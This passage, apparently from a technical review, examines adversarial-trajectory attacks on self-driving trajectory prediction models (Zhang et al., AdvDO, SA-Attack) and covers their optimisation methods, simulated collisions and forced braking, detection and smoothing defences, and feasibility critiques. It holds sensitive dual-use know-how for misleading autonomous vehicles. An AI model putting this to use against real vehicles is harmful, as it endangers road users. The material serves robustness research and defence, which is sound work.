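For example, suppose a car in Apolloscape drives straight at a steady speed, and a perturbation shifts its positions alternately 0.3 m left and 0.3 m right. The sideways acceleration is 4.8 m/s² and the sideways jerk is 19.2 m/s³. The acceleration limit would allow a θ of 0.40, but the jerk limit allows only 0.16. The attack scales the shifts by the smaller value, which reduces them to about 5 cm to each side.

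This rule is easy to program, and the result always obeys the limits as long as the recorded path did. But the rule shrinks every shift by the same factor. If the perturbation above also included a gentle half-metre drift at some other point, the drift would shrink to 8 cm, even though it broke no limit. Moving to the nearest allowed perturbation, as projected gradient descent normally does, would keep more of the drift. The attack can therefore miss paths that are both drivable and harmful. This may partly explain why the attack barely raised the error once Cao and colleagues gave it limits for real vehicles.

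The white-box version scales the perturbation in this way before each gradient step, for up to 100 rounds. The attacker can choose to maximise ADE, FDE, or the average deviation to the left, right, front or rear. The black-box version uses particle swarm optimisation with ten candidate perturbations. In each of up to 100 rounds, every candidate moves partly towards the best perturbation it has reached so far and partly towards the best that any of the ten has reached.

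### Results on recorded traffic

Zhang and colleagues attacked three prediction models on three datasets, using 100 randomly chosen scenarios from each dataset. Apolloscape and nuScenes cover city streets, and NGSIM covers American motorways. FQA receives only positions, GRIP++ also receives headings, and Trajectron++ receives quantities such as speed and can also use a map. Only nuScenes includes a map, so they ran Trajectron++ on that dataset both with and without it, which made ten combinations in total.

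When the attack targeted only a single forecast, it raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150% on average. Attacks aimed in a particular direction moved the forecast by an average of 2.03 m sideways or 3.84 m along the road. In 62.2% of attacks, the deviation exceeded half a lane width (1.85 m). This percentage appears to include deviations along the road, where lane width has little relevance because a car at 50 km/h covers 1.85 m in about an eighth of a second.

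The averages combine very different results. On NGSIM, GRIP++'s ADE rose by 27%, from 7.29 to 9.24 m. On Apolloscape, Trajectron++'s rose more than fivefold, from 1.31 to 7.11 m. Percentages can also make accurate models look fragile. With the nuScenes map, Trajectron++'s ADE rose from 2.69 to 6.81 m, and without the map it rose from 5.31 to 8.73 m. The map made the model more accurate both in ordinary traffic and under attack, yet the percentage rise is 153% with it and 64% without.

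Two further experiments on Apolloscape were closer to what an attacker would face on the road. One reduced the maximum shift from 1 m to 0.2 m, and the other required a single path to distort every forecast over three seconds.

| Attack on Apolloscape | Rise in ADE | Rise in FDE | Average sideways deviation | Attacks above 1.85 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast, shifts up to 1 m | 239% | 206% | 2.49 m | 53.6% |
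| One forecast, shifts up to 0.2 m | 86% | 80% | 1.31 m | 27% |
| Three seconds of forecasts, shifts up to 1 m | 142% | 127% | 0.95 m | 22% |

The three-second result matters most for safety, because the ego vehicle can recover from one bad forecast. Three seconds of Apolloscape data contain six forecasts, which together use eleven observed positions. The newest input to one forecast is an older input to the next, so the attacker can't tailor that position to either forecast. The sideways deviation drops to about half the threshold, though more than a fifth of the attacks still exceed the threshold.

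The 0.2 m result shows how little a path has to change, but it is hard to interpret as a threat because a self-driving car's error in tracking a nearby vehicle might be close to that. Tracking noise could then obscure the planned pattern, or occasionally produce a harmful one without an attacker.

Particle swarm search, which doesn't use the model's parameters, did about as well as the white-box attack, so hiding those parameters gives little protection by itself. Zhang and colleagues attribute this result to the small search space. A single-forecast attack on Apolloscape chooses only twelve numbers, two coordinates for each of six positions, and the limits rule out most combinations. The white-box attack used smaller shifts overall because the gradient steered it away from changes that didn't increase the error. Paths computed against a different model were less reliable. They raised the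 error in 90% of cases, but the size of the increase depended on the target. Paths computed for Trajectron++ kept 65% of their effect when used on FQA, while paths computed for FQA kept only 17% when used on Trajectron++.

Some of the error under attack would occur without the attack. All three models predict poorly on the recorded path when a car brakes for a stop sign or begins a turn with little warning. In scenarios with an average acceleration above 1 m/s², ADE was higher than in calmer ones, by 31% without an attack and by 20% with one.

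### From a wrong forecast to a braking car

In a three-second attack on GRIP++, the fake lane change required braking at 12 m/s² under Apollo's planning rules. *Massive Trajectory Matching and Construction from Aerial Videos* (2022), a study of vehicle tracking, gives 9 m/s² as the physical limit for braking and 3 m/s² as the limit for comfort. Even at full braking, a real car would therefore overshoot the planned stopping point.

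The attack can also shift the forecast along the road. In another case, the attacking vehicle drives about 10 m ahead of the ego vehicle at nearly constant speed. The perturbation again lasts three seconds, but with shifts of up to 1 m. It keeps the attacking vehicle on the same route but makes its speed fluctuate. The forecast now falls 2.99 m too far back on average, compared with 0.22 m before the attack, and at one step the predicted path is only half as long as it was. The planner slows the ego vehicle as if the car ahead were braking. The danger depends on the gap between the cars and on any traffic behind.

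Zhang and colleagues then reproduced a fake lane change against the complete Apollo 6.0 software, whose own prediction network reads two seconds of history at ten positions a second. They built the scene in LGSVL, LG's driving simulator. Apollo predicted a lane change that didn't happen, and the simulated ego vehicle braked hard, as their project page *Prediction-ADV* confirms. This is better evidence than a large ADE, because the false prediction passed through a full driving system and changed what the car did. But it doesn't show that a car can drive the path, because a simulator can put the attacking vehicle exactly where the attacker wants it at every instant, with no steering delay or tyre slip.

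In 75 Apolloscape scenarios, the attack kept 95% of its effect when the attacker had to forecast the surrounding traffic. The attacker saw the first three seconds, used GRIP++ to forecast everyone else's motion over the next three, and computed a path for that period. The ADE was 6.82 m, against 7.14 m in the main experiment, where the attacker knew the true motion. The small difference is unsurprising, because deleting half or all of the surrounding vehicles hardly changed the error under attack.

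Imperfect driving is a more serious problem for the attacker than imperfect forecasts, and the tests leave out the errors a driver or controller would add. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, identifies physically reproducing the optimised trajectory with precision as the key challenge for this family of attacks.

### Detecting the path, or smoothing it

Zhang and colleagues noticed that their adversarial trajectories keep changing acceleration, which ordinary drivers seldom do. Their simple check therefore calculates the variance of acceleration over three seconds and raises an alarm above a threshold. It has an 88% detection rate and a 27% false alarm rate. If one nearby vehicle in 10,000 were an attacker, those rates would mean about 3,000 false alarms for every real detection. An attacker who knew the threshold could also add it to the limits on the trajectory and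 accept a weaker attack.

A support vector machine, a standard type of classifier, did worse than the variance rule when Zhang and colleagues trained it on the size and direction of the acceleration. Jiao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories*, tried an acceleration-based classifier of this type on two other datasets, Argoverse 1 and 2. Its chance of ranking a random adversarial trajectory as more suspicious than a random normal one was between 0.59 and 0.75, where guessing would give 0.5. A neural network that also takes in the map and the surrounding traffic scored between 0.93 and 0.98, so adversarial paths seem to stand out less in their acceleration than in how they fit the scene. However, the network had been trained on attacks of the same type, and no one had designed the attacks to evade it. When it was trained only on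 attacks that push the forecast sideways and then tested on attacks that maximise the overall error, its score fell from 0.93 to 0.89.

Instead of raising an alarm, a defence can smooth the path before it reaches the prediction model. Zhang and colleagues replaced each position with the average of itself and its two neighbours. This shrinks a zigzag that changes sides at every position to a third of its width but barely changes a slow drift. They assumed that the attacker knows about the smoothing and allows for it. Smoothing every trajectory cut the error under attack by 13% but raised the error in ordinary traffic by 28%, because the model had been trained on unsmoothed paths. Smoothing only the trajectories that the variance detector flagged cut the error under attack by 12% and raised the error in ordinary traffic by 6%.

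Retraining with smoothed trajectories and random perturbations in the training data helped more, reducing the error under attack by 26% but raising the ordinary error by 11%. In the fake lane change, it reduced the deviation from 1.27 to 0.91 m and the braking demand from 12 to 6 m/s², which is still hard braking. Smoothing also worked against the fake braking attack, which relies on fluctuating speed. Neither smoothing nor retraining helped when the attacking vehicle hid a real lane change, because that path is already smooth. This is a problem for the defender because smooth paths are also the easiest for an attacker to drive.

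### Why statistical limits are weak

The same formula gives limits that vary too much between datasets to describe what a car can do. The limit on acceleration along the path is 9.9 m/s² for Apolloscape and 1.5 m/s² for NGSIM, although both datasets record ordinary traffic. A car accelerating at 9.9 m/s² would reach 100 km/h in 2.8 seconds, which hardly any road car can do. A limit of 1.5 m/s² rules out a comfortable stop at a red light.

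Part of the spread in any dataset comes from tracking errors. Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting (2008), in *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data*, give the formula for errors that are independent from one position to the next. If the positions have an error with standard deviation σₓ, the computed acceleration has an error of

σ_A = √6 · σₓ / Δt²

With a position error of 10 cm and 0.5 s between positions, the standard deviation of the computed acceleration is 0.98 m/s². Three standard deviations are 2.9 m/s², which exceeds the nuScenes limit even if the car is moving at constant velocity. With 0.2 s between positions, three standard deviations are 18 m/s².

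The recordings in NGSIM, for example, can contain large errors. Cameras filmed the traffic from tall buildings, and in the earliest release two thirds of all accelerations are at least 3 m/s² in magnitude. Thiemann and colleagues describe a driver who, according to the data, switches between hard acceleration and hard braking several times a second. In the later releases, about a tenth of the values still exceed 3 m/s² in magnitude. Coifman and Li (2017) conclude in *A critical evaluation of the Next Generation Simulation (NGSIM) vehicle trajectory dataset* that no cleaning or interpolation of the published data can correct its errors.

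Oddly, NGSIM has the strictest limits of the three. If a tenth of the accelerations lie beyond 3 m/s² and the mean is near zero, three standard deviations are at least 2.8 m/s², almost twice the 1.5 m/s² that Zhang and colleagues report. Their figure must come from smoother data, perhaps partly because they use five positions a second while the later releases have ten. So the limit depends on data processing as well as on how people drove.

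Cao and colleagues object to dataset limits because the highest acceleration in nuScenes is over 20 m/s². This is slightly unfair, since the attack doesn't use the highest value, and its limit for nuScenes is 2.6 m/s². But extreme values still raise the limit by increasing the standard deviation. Suppose that real accelerations have a standard deviation of 1 m/s², which gives a limit of 3 m/s². If one reading in 200 is a tracking glitch of 20 m/s², the standard deviation rises to 1.7 m/s² and the limit to 5.2 m/s².

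The other weakness is that the attack limits each quantity independently of the others. A car's top acceleration falls as its speed rises, but the attack allows 9.9 m/s² at any speed up to the maximum. Even together, the two limits along the path allow strange driving. In Apolloscape, a car could switch every half second between 26 cm ahead of its recorded position and 26 cm behind it. It would satisfy both limits while alternating at each step between accelerating and braking at 4.2 m/s². No driver could work the pedals like that, and the motion between the listed positions would need about twice that acceleration and braking.

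The attack limits sideways acceleration but not curvature, so at low speed it permits almost any turn. At 1 m/s, the nuScenes limit of 0.9 m/s² allows a turning radius of about 1.1 m, but a family car needs nearly 4 m. This is probably why Cao and colleagues found that 9% to 14% of the attack's paths on nuScenes, depending on the model, broke their curvature limit. One of these paths turned almost 90 degrees within a short distance. *Realistic Adversarial Attacks for Robustness Evaluation of Trajectory Prediction Models* (Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, 2025) also found impossibly tight average turns in two attacks, including this one. Recorded traffic is a poor guide to curvature anyway. According to *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025), 25% of the real trajectories in one part of Argoverse 2 contain a turn too tight for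 a car, compared with 12% that contain an impossible acceleration.

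## Changing acceleration and steering instead of positions: AdvDO

Zhang and colleagues shift positions and then shrink the shifts until the path fits within their limits. Later in 2022, Cao and colleagues published AdvDO (adversarial dynamic optimisation), which changes the attacking vehicle's acceleration and curvature instead of shifting its positions directly. A kinematic bicycle model computes the resulting positions, so every path AdvDO considers is feasible under that model. With limits meant for real vehicles, AdvDO raised the prediction error about thirty times as much as the earlier attack did. Part of that rise may not be a failure of the prediction model, because the attack can leave the vehicle at a different position and speed from those recorded.

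### Searching among control inputs

An attack that sets the car's position every 0.1 s can produce the impossible 10 cm zigzag described earlier. If the attack instead sets the curvature at each step, up to 0.05 per metre in either direction, a car travelling at 10 m/s that changes sides at every step can zigzag at most 1.25 cm to either side. The attack doesn't need a rule to reject the 10 cm zigzag, because no permitted inputs generate it.

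Limits are also easier to enforce on inputs than on positions. An acceleration depends on three successive positions, so moving one position to fix one acceleration can push the next past its limit. Zhang and colleagues therefore scale the whole perturbation at once. In AdvDO, each input has its own lower and upper bound. If a gradient step pushes an input past a bound, the attack resets that input to the bound and leaves the others unchanged. This gives the nearest permitted set of inputs, as projected gradient descent requires.

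The drawback is that each input affects every later position. An extra 1 m/s² of acceleration during the first half second leaves the car 12.5 cm ahead by then, and 62.5 cm ahead one second later. Cao and colleagues made the bicycle model differentiable so that they could calculate how each input changes the forecast, by passing the gradient from the prediction error back through the positions to the inputs. AdvSim, an earlier generator of crash scenarios, also kept its paths drivable, but it searched without gradients, a method Cao and colleagues call slow and unreliable.

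### Filling in the motion between recorded positions

AdvDO has to estimate the original acceleration and steering before it can change them. The positions in nuScenes are half a second apart, which is too sparse for a good estimate, so AdvDO first reconstructs a denser trajectory through them.

AdvDO starts by joining the positions with straight lines, which produces unrealistic inputs. For example, suppose a car averages 10 m/s over one half second and 11 m/s over the next. With a time step of 0.1 s, the straight-line version stays at 10 m/s and then gains 1 m/s in a single step, an acceleration of 10 m/s². The real car probably accelerated at about 2 m/s² throughout. An optimiser then adjusts the acceleration and curvature at every time step to reduce two penalties, one for missing the recorded positions and one for heading, speed, acceleration or curvature outside a range set for real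 vehicles. In the published experiments, the optimiser runs for five iterations.

This gives the attack a separate estimate for each trajectory, whereas Zhang and colleagues used one set of limits for a whole dataset. The reconstruction can also smooth out impossible readings, such as the accelerations above 20 m/s² in nuScenes, because it penalizes deviations from the recorded positions but doesn't forbid them. The attack may therefore start from a path slightly different from the recorded one.

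The reconstruction also cannot recover how the car actually moved between two positions, since many motions pass through the same points. This hardly matters to an attacker, who needs only one drivable path that produces the positions the prediction model will receive.

### The loss and the bounds

Starting from the reconstructed inputs, AdvDO runs 30 rounds of projected gradient descent to minimise

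L = −(prediction error) + 0.3 · (collision term) + 0.1 · (closeness term) + γ · (dynamics term)

The paper prints the prediction error with a plus sign, but an optimiser that minimises the sum has to subtract it. The paper also gives no value for γ.

The prediction error is the ADE. The collision term penalizes trajectories that bring the attacking vehicle close to others. It is the average of 1/(d + 1) over the other vehicles, where d is the distance to each in metres, so each vehicle's contribution falls from 1 at contact to 0.1 at 9 m.

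The closeness term keeps the path near the original. Cao and colleagues set a tolerance ε of 1 m, and for a displacement d the term is

d/ε − sigmoid(d/ε) + 0.5

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The term is 0 for no displacement, 0.77 at 1 m and 1.62 at 2 m, with no sharp increase at the tolerance. If the formula applies to each position separately, going from 1 m to 2 m adds 0.085 to the loss after weighting. The extra metre then lowers the total loss whenever it raises the average prediction error by more than about 9 cm.

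The dynamics term has the same form, applied to how far each quantity lies between its lower and upper bounds. The printed formula looks wrong, because the term keeps falling as a quantity drops, even below the lower bound. For acceleration, that would favour the hardest possible braking. This may only be a misprint, and separate hard bounds on acceleration and curvature keep the inputs within limits.

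The paper takes these bounds from AdvSim and doesn't list their values. Schumann and colleagues, who adapted the method in 2025, let the attack change acceleration by at most 2 m/s² and curvature by at most 0.05 per metre, and they credit AdvDO for these caps. On a straight road at 10 m/s, using the whole curvature cap takes 5 m/s² of lateral acceleration, slightly above the half-grip limit of Polack and colleagues for a dry road. Cao and colleagues call their paths dynamically feasible, but AdvDO checks only kinematics and input limits. In their 2026 study of defences, Schumann and colleagues more accurately describe their own version of the attack as "kinematically constrained".

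AdvDO comes in two versions. Opt-init fixes the attacking vehicle's state at the start of the observed history and lets the vehicle end somewhere new. Opt-end fixes the state at the last observed moment, so the vehicle ends where it did in the recording. To cause errors in several consecutive forecasts, the attack adds up their losses and optimises one longer path. Only Opt-init can do this, because the last observed position of one forecast is part of the history of the next, and fixing the last state each time would leave almost nothing to change.

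### The same limits with two search methods

Cao and colleagues tested AdvDO against two prediction models, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. AgentFormer is a transformer in which one vehicle's state at one time can directly influence another's at a later time. For comparison, the team ran the attack of Zhang and colleagues twice, once with its original limits from dataset statistics and once with limits for real vehicles and a direct bound on curvature. The table gives the ADE in metres.

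| Prediction model | No attack | Zhang and colleagues, dataset limits | Zhang and colleagues, vehicle limits | AdvDO, Opt-end | AdvDO, Opt-init |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

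For AgentFormer with a map, 10% of the earlier attack's paths broke the curvature limit. With vehicle limits, none did, but the attack raised ADE by only 0.05 m instead of 0.51 m. So about nine tenths of the attack's effect depended on its loose limits.

That drop is surprisingly large, given that 90% of the paths were already within the curvature limit. If the other 10% accounted for all of it, each of those paths would have had to add about 4.6 m of error, nine times the average. The new limits also cover speed and acceleration, which may partly explain the drop, since the 10% counts only breaches of the curvature limit. The scaling rule probably added to it, because a single breach anywhere shrinks the whole perturbation. If a tracking glitch puts the recorded path itself outside the limits, the rule may prevent any attack.

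AdvDO also broke no curvature limits, because its bounds prevent it, but it still raised the ADE by 1.56 m. Testing AgentFormer only with the corrected version of the earlier attack would have suggested that a drivable path could hardly affect the model. The error in that test was only 1.88 m because the attack's search got stuck. A robustness test therefore needs both strict limits and an attack that searches well within them.

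The two attacks differ in how they limit displacement as well as in how they search. The earlier attack never moves a position by more than a metre, while AdvDO only penalises large displacements. Even so, AdvDO didn't stray further on average. The Fréchet distance, which measures how far apart two curves get when they are traced as closely together as possible, was 43% smaller for Opt-init's paths than for those of the earlier attack with its original limits. Opt-end has less freedom at the end of the path, where displacement matters most, but it still raised the ADE by 0.40 m, eight times as much as the earlier attack under vehicle limits.

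Other measures show less harm. Cao and colleagues also weighted each error by how strongly the forecast influences the ego vehicle's plan. For AgentFormer with a map, the weighted ADE rose by 49%, compared with 85% for the plain ADE, so some of the extra error made little difference to the planner. The attack also had little effect on forecasts for other vehicles. Those forecasts had an ADE of 2.03 m under attack, compared with AgentFormer's average of 1.83 m in ordinary traffic.

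The attack worked better in fast traffic and on straighter roads. At higher speeds, the same forecasting error puts the predicted position farther from the true one. On a bend, the attacking vehicle already uses part of its permitted curvature, and a real vehicle would also use part of its grip, leaving less for the attack. Paths computed for a model with a map kept at least 77% of their effect on the same model without one, and vice versa.

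### Simulated collisions

To test whether the wrong forecasts cause crashes, Cao and colleagues fed them to two planners. The rule-based planner keeps the ego vehicle in the middle of its lane. The other samples possible paths along the road and follows one using model predictive control, which repeatedly picks the best sequence of inputs over a short horizon. In the open-loop test, the ego vehicle makes one six-second plan and follows it to the end. In the closed-loop test, it makes a new plan every half second, and the attack has to mislead it for three seconds.

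| Outcome in 150 scenes | Open loop, rule-based | Open loop, predictive control | Closed loop, rule-based | Closed loop, predictive control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 26 | 10 | 12 | 7 |
| Left the road | none possible | 43 | none possible | 23 |

In the closed-loop tests, which are closer to real driving, the predictive planner still left the road in 15% of scenes and collided in 5%. Replanning let the ego vehicle recover from some bad forecasts, which roughly halved most of the counts. The rule-based planner collided more often because it can't swerve to avoid an oncoming car, while the predictive planner can swerve and sometimes ends up off the road.

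These counts are hard to attribute to the attack, because Cao and colleagues don't report how often the same planners crash without one. The other vehicles replay their recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does. In one published example, a false forecast makes the ego vehicle stop and the car behind runs into it, where a real driver might have braked. Opt-end can't attack a series of forecasts, so the closed-loop results also depend on Opt-init, which has the weakness of letting the attacking vehicle end up somewhere new.

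### The human study

A path that a car could drive can still be strange. Cao and colleagues showed five people with driving licences 50 adversarial trajectories, drawn on maps with lanes and crossings. On average, each person judged 2.2 of the 50 (4.4%) to break a traffic rule, with a standard deviation of 1.3.

The study supports only a narrow conclusion because the participants judged legality, and it is hard to tell from a line on a map whether a car brakes or steers abruptly. The study also lacked a comparison with unaltered trajectories, some of which the same people might have marked as rule-breaking. According to the paper's supplement, even Opt-end sometimes produces large turning rates, though within the limits.

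### Training on drivable attacks

The full results of training AgentFormer against each attack, again as ADE in metres, show what this defence costs.

| AgentFormer trained on | Ordinary traffic | Attack by Zhang and colleagues | AdvDO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic only | 1.83 | 2.34 | 3.39 |
| Attack by Zhang and colleagues | 2.69 | 2.72 | 2.81 |
| AdvDO | 2.38 | 2.42 | 2.54 |

Training on AdvDO gave better results than the earlier attack did in every column. Training on the earlier attack even made the model worse against that same attack, with an ADE of 2.72 m compared with 2.34 m for the undefended model. Cao and colleagues think the unrealistic paths may be to blame. But AdvDO is also the stronger attack, and training on a stronger attack may help whether or not a car could drive its paths. Separating the two explanations would require training on an attack that is as strong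 as AdvDO but ignores vehicle limits.

Even the better defence adds 0.55 m of error in ordinary traffic. Under attack, it removes 0.85 m, or 54% of the rise that AdvDO caused. It would therefore lower the overall average error only if AdvDO affected more than 39% of forecasts. A developer might still use it to prevent rare crashes, but worse forecasts in ordinary traffic can cause crashes too.

The same method can also produce non-adversarial training data. When Cao and colleagues used it to push recorded paths forwards, backwards, left or right, and added the results to the training set, AgentFormer's ADE in ordinary traffic fell from 1.83 to 1.69 m. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (2022), by largely the same team, combined similar drivable data with adversarial training to better balance ordinary accuracy and robustness. With the resulting model connected to a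 planner, the rate of serious accidents under attack, such as collisions and driving off the road, fell by 100% relative to the undefended model.

### Choosing the forecast, and penalising sharp steering

AdvDO makes the forecast as wrong as possible but doesn't control the direction of the error, so the result may be harmless. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Network Trajectory Predictors* (Tan, Wang and Kantaros, 2023) lets the attacker specify the false forecast. For example, the attacker may want the ego vehicle to predict that the attacking vehicle will cut in between two cars. The attack minimises the distance between the forecast and this target, with more weight on the later positions, subject to constraints on the path.

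In 100 scenarios from each dataset, the attack brought the forecasts close to their targets. For GRIP++ on Apolloscape, the targets were on average 2.36 m from the true future, and the attack brought the forecast to within 0.14 m of them. For Trajectron++ on nuScenes, those distances were 0.94 m and 0.03 m. The attack could not reach a target that required the attacking vehicle to appear much faster than it was unless the constraints were loosened.

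Tan and colleagues' constraints are weaker than AdvDO's, though. They shift positions and use the statistical limits of Zhang and colleagues, but scale each position's shift separately. They leave dynamically feasible paths to future work, so their results show how precisely an attacker can control a forecast, but not whether a car could drive the path.

Tan and colleagues did test a form of imperfect driving. They moved each position of the adversarial path at random by up to 2% of the spacing between positions, which is 10 cm for a car travelling at 10 m/s with half a second between positions. The average distance to the target grew but stayed between 0.10 and 0.51 m. A driver or controller with errors of that size might still succeed, though real errors tend to build up in one direction instead of averaging out like random noise. Computing one path took between 13 and 162 seconds on average,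 which is too long in traffic, so they suggest preparing a library of paths in advance.

AdvDO puts no limit on how quickly the curvature changes, a gap that Dong and colleagues address in *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* (2024). According to the 2025 study by Schumann and colleagues, Dong and colleagues penalise both the curvature and its rate of change, which favours gradual steering. They use Lagrangian relaxation, which replaces hard constraints with weighted penalties, and measure the forecast error in coordinates that run along and across the road.

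Dong and colleagues report success rates above 87% on two prediction models and two datasets, and their paths made a self-driving car brake hard in a production-grade simulator. The smoother steering should make the paths easier to drive and harder to detect. But a penalty alone can't guarantee smooth steering, because the optimiser will still produce some sharp steering if that increases the prediction error enough. Combining the penalty with AdvDO's hard bounds would both encourage smooth steering and limit how sharp it can get.

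### Later criticism

Li and colleagues object that AdvDO needs access to the model's internals and that its hand-set constraints are too simple for real vehicle dynamics. Both points are fair, the second particularly for tyre grip at higher speeds, but their own attack doesn't limit acceleration or steering. They also argue that optimisers get stuck in poor solutions when constraints are rigid. This describes the corrected version of the earlier attack well but fits AdvDO less well, since AdvDO had stricter limits than the original attack and still found much larger errors.

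An attacker who has the control inputs may still be unable to reproduce the trajectory by replaying them. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) notes that attacks of this kind require the vehicle to follow one specific trajectory. To mislead AgentFormer for three seconds, the attacking vehicle has to follow a path lasting about 4.5 seconds. If its real acceleration is off by a constant 0.2 m/s², it will be 2 m out of place by the end. To stay on the path, it would need a controller that keeps measuring its position and correcting the inputs, and these corrections would also change the path that the ego vehicle observes.

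Yin and colleagues write that AdvDO's path gradually drifts away from the original, which causes an anomaly where it meets the recorded future. The path drifts because AdvDO changes the car's inputs, and a small change in acceleration adds up over time. The drift also inflates the measured error. Suppose the recorded car keeps a constant speed, and the attack adds 0.26 m/s² of acceleration throughout the 1.5 seconds of observed history. By the end, the car is only 29 cm ahead of its recorded position but is moving 0.39 m/s faster. A forecast that correctly continues at the new speed for six seconds will have an ADE of about 1.56 m against the recorded future, which happens to equal the rise that Opt-init caused in AgentFormer with a map.

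That doesn't prove that drift caused the rise, since nobody has reported how much of it comes from the changed speed and heading. Opt-end gives an indication, because it returns the attacking vehicle to its recorded state by the last observed moment. The recorded future is therefore still drivable and a fair standard for the forecast. Opt-end's rise of 0.40 m is about a quarter of Opt-init's, and for Trajectron++ with a map, the share is nearly half. The criticism from Yin and colleagues therefore applies to Opt-init but not to Opt-end, and Opt-end's smaller figures are better evidence of how far a drivable path can mislead these models.

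## Searching freely first, then repairing or checking the path: SA-Attack and DTP-Attack

Yin and colleagues, who objected to the drift in AdvDO's paths, developed SA-Attack (speed-adaptive stealthy adversarial attack) as an alternative. It first searches for a path that misleads the prediction model, ignoring whether a car could drive it. A simulated driver then repairs the path by following it as closely as a car can. The repaired paths are gentle enough for almost any car, though part of their effect may come from the repair itself. In March 2026 Li and colleagues, including three of SA-Attack's four developers, published DTP-Attack, which skips the repair and relies on staying close to the car's original path. This is reasonable only because its datasets list just two positions a second.

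### Finding a damaging shape

SA-Attack starts from 20 random perturbations of the observed positions and improves them with projected gradient descent for up to 50 rounds. Yin and colleagues call this search unconstrained. It does not limit speed, acceleration or curvature, but no position may move more than 1 m. The most damaging result becomes the reference path, which may contain motion that no real car could perform.

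SA-Attack and DTP-Attack search freely first on the premise that an optimiser that has to obey physical limits throughout tends to get stuck on a weak attack. The corrected version of the 2022 attack by Zhang and colleagues got stuck in this way in the AdvDO experiments.

Before the repair, SA-Attack extends the reference path at both ends. It adds the position just before the observed history to the start, if the recording has it, and the first position of the recorded future to the end. With nuScenes, this gives six positions spanning 2.5 seconds. The driver has to finish at a position the recorded car passed through, so the path can't drift away as AdvDO's Opt-init paths do.

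### Following the shape by pure pursuit

The simulated driver steers by pure pursuit. It picks a point on the path a set distance ahead, steers along the circular arc that leads there, and keeps picking new points as it moves. The set distance is called the look-ahead distance. Coulter (1992), in *Implementation of the Pure Pursuit Path Tracking Algorithm*, traces the method to the Terragator, a six-wheeled outdoor robot of the early 1980s, and derives the arc as follows. Put the car at the origin, facing along the y axis, with the target at (x, y) and a look-ahead distance of l. If the arc has radius r, its centre lies at (r, 0), and

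x² + y² = l²  
(r − x)² + y² = r²

Solving for r gives l² / 2x, so the curvature is

κ = 2x / l²

The car therefore needs only the target's sideways offset x and the look-ahead distance. For example, a target 20 m away and 1 m to the side requires a curvature of 0.005 per metre, or a turning radius of 200 m.

Coulter also describes two weaknesses, both of which arise because the method takes no account of what the vehicle can do. It can request a sharp change of curvature at high speed, which makes the rear of the vehicle skid. It also assumes that the steering responds instantly, so a real vehicle returns to the path more slowly than planned. SA-Attack reduces both problems by limiting how fast the curvature can change. At each step, the simulated driver does the following:

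1. Set the look-ahead distance to twice the car's average speed in the scene.
2. Calculate the curvature that pure pursuit requests.
3. Choose a rate of change that brings the current curvature towards the requested one, within a limit.
4. Drive 0.2 m along a clothoid, a curve whose curvature changes steadily with distance.

These steps repeat until the car reaches the recorded position at the end. Along each arc, with c for the chosen rate of change and s for the distance driven,

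κ(s) = κ₀ + c·s  
θ(s) = θ₀ + κ₀·s + c·s²/2

and adding up small movements in the direction θ gives the position. Suppose the limit on c were 0.005 per metre for each metre driven. To go from straight ahead to a curvature of 0.05 per metre, the car would need 10 m, or 50 arcs. On a path computed from half-second positions alone, the same change could happen in a single step.

The short arcs also define how the car moves between recorded positions, which an attack that only shifts positions does not do. At 10 m/s, the car covers 25 arcs in half a second. SA-Attack specifies this whole motion, then samples it at the spacing the prediction model expects.

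### What the repair limits

Only the rate of change of curvature has an explicit limit. Yin and colleagues take this limit from a vehicle model that Fassbender, Heinrich and Wuensche published in 2016 for planning in tight urban spaces, but they don't give its value. They say it represents the largest steering angle, but it actually restricts how fast the driver can turn the wheel, whereas a largest angle would limit the curvature itself. They list no limits on lateral acceleration, tyre grip, braking or forward acceleration.

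In practice, the look-ahead distance probably does more than the explicit limit to keep the path gentle. A driver who looks τ seconds ahead at speed v has a look-ahead distance of vτ. Putting this into the pure pursuit formula gives

lateral acceleration = v²κ = 2x / τ²

The speed cancels out, so with a look-ahead of two seconds, a target 1 m to the side requires a lateral acceleration of 0.5 m/s² whether the car is in a car park or on a motorway. That is about a twentieth of what dry tyres can hold. This is an advantage over a fixed limit on curvature, which permits impossible cornering at high speed.

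The same rule can require too much steering at walking pace. A car moving at 1 m/s uses a lookahead distance of 2 m, so a target 1 m to the side requires a curvature of 0.5 per metre. This corresponds to a turning radius of 2 m, about half the minimum for a family car. The borrowed vehicle model may prevent such turns, but a limit on the rate of change alone would only delay them.

A long look-ahead also smooths out the shape that the search found, since, as Coulter notes, a longer distance makes it harder to follow a winding path. Yin and colleagues don't state their unit of speed. If it is metres per second, SA-Attack's driver looks two seconds ahead on a path that lasts 2.5 seconds. The first target is then the last observed position, and half a second later the target is the recorded position after it, so the search's shifts to the three earlier positions would hardly affect the result.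 If the unit is metres per half-second step, the look-ahead is one second and more of the shape remains, but the lateral acceleration for a 1 m offset rises to 2 m/s².

### Gentle paths and large errors

Yin and colleagues tested SA-Attack on GRIP++ and Trajectron++ in 100 scenarios each from nuScenes and Apolloscape, and also ran Trajectron++ with the nuScenes map. Across the five combinations, the attack raised average ADE by 120%, from 2.57 to 5.66 m. On nuScenes, it was about as effective against GRIP++ as the 2022 attack, and clearly more effective against Trajectron++.

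The SA-Attack paper uses the highest acceleration on each path to measure how hard it would be to drive. No SA-Attack path needed more than 1.8 m/s², and about 28% needed between 0.02 and 0.37 m/s², which a passenger would barely feel. In the paper's own implementation of the 2022 attack, about 37% of paths needed between 2.15 and 4.17 m/s², and about 10% exceeded 6 m/s², which the paper takes as the usual maximum for an ordinary car.

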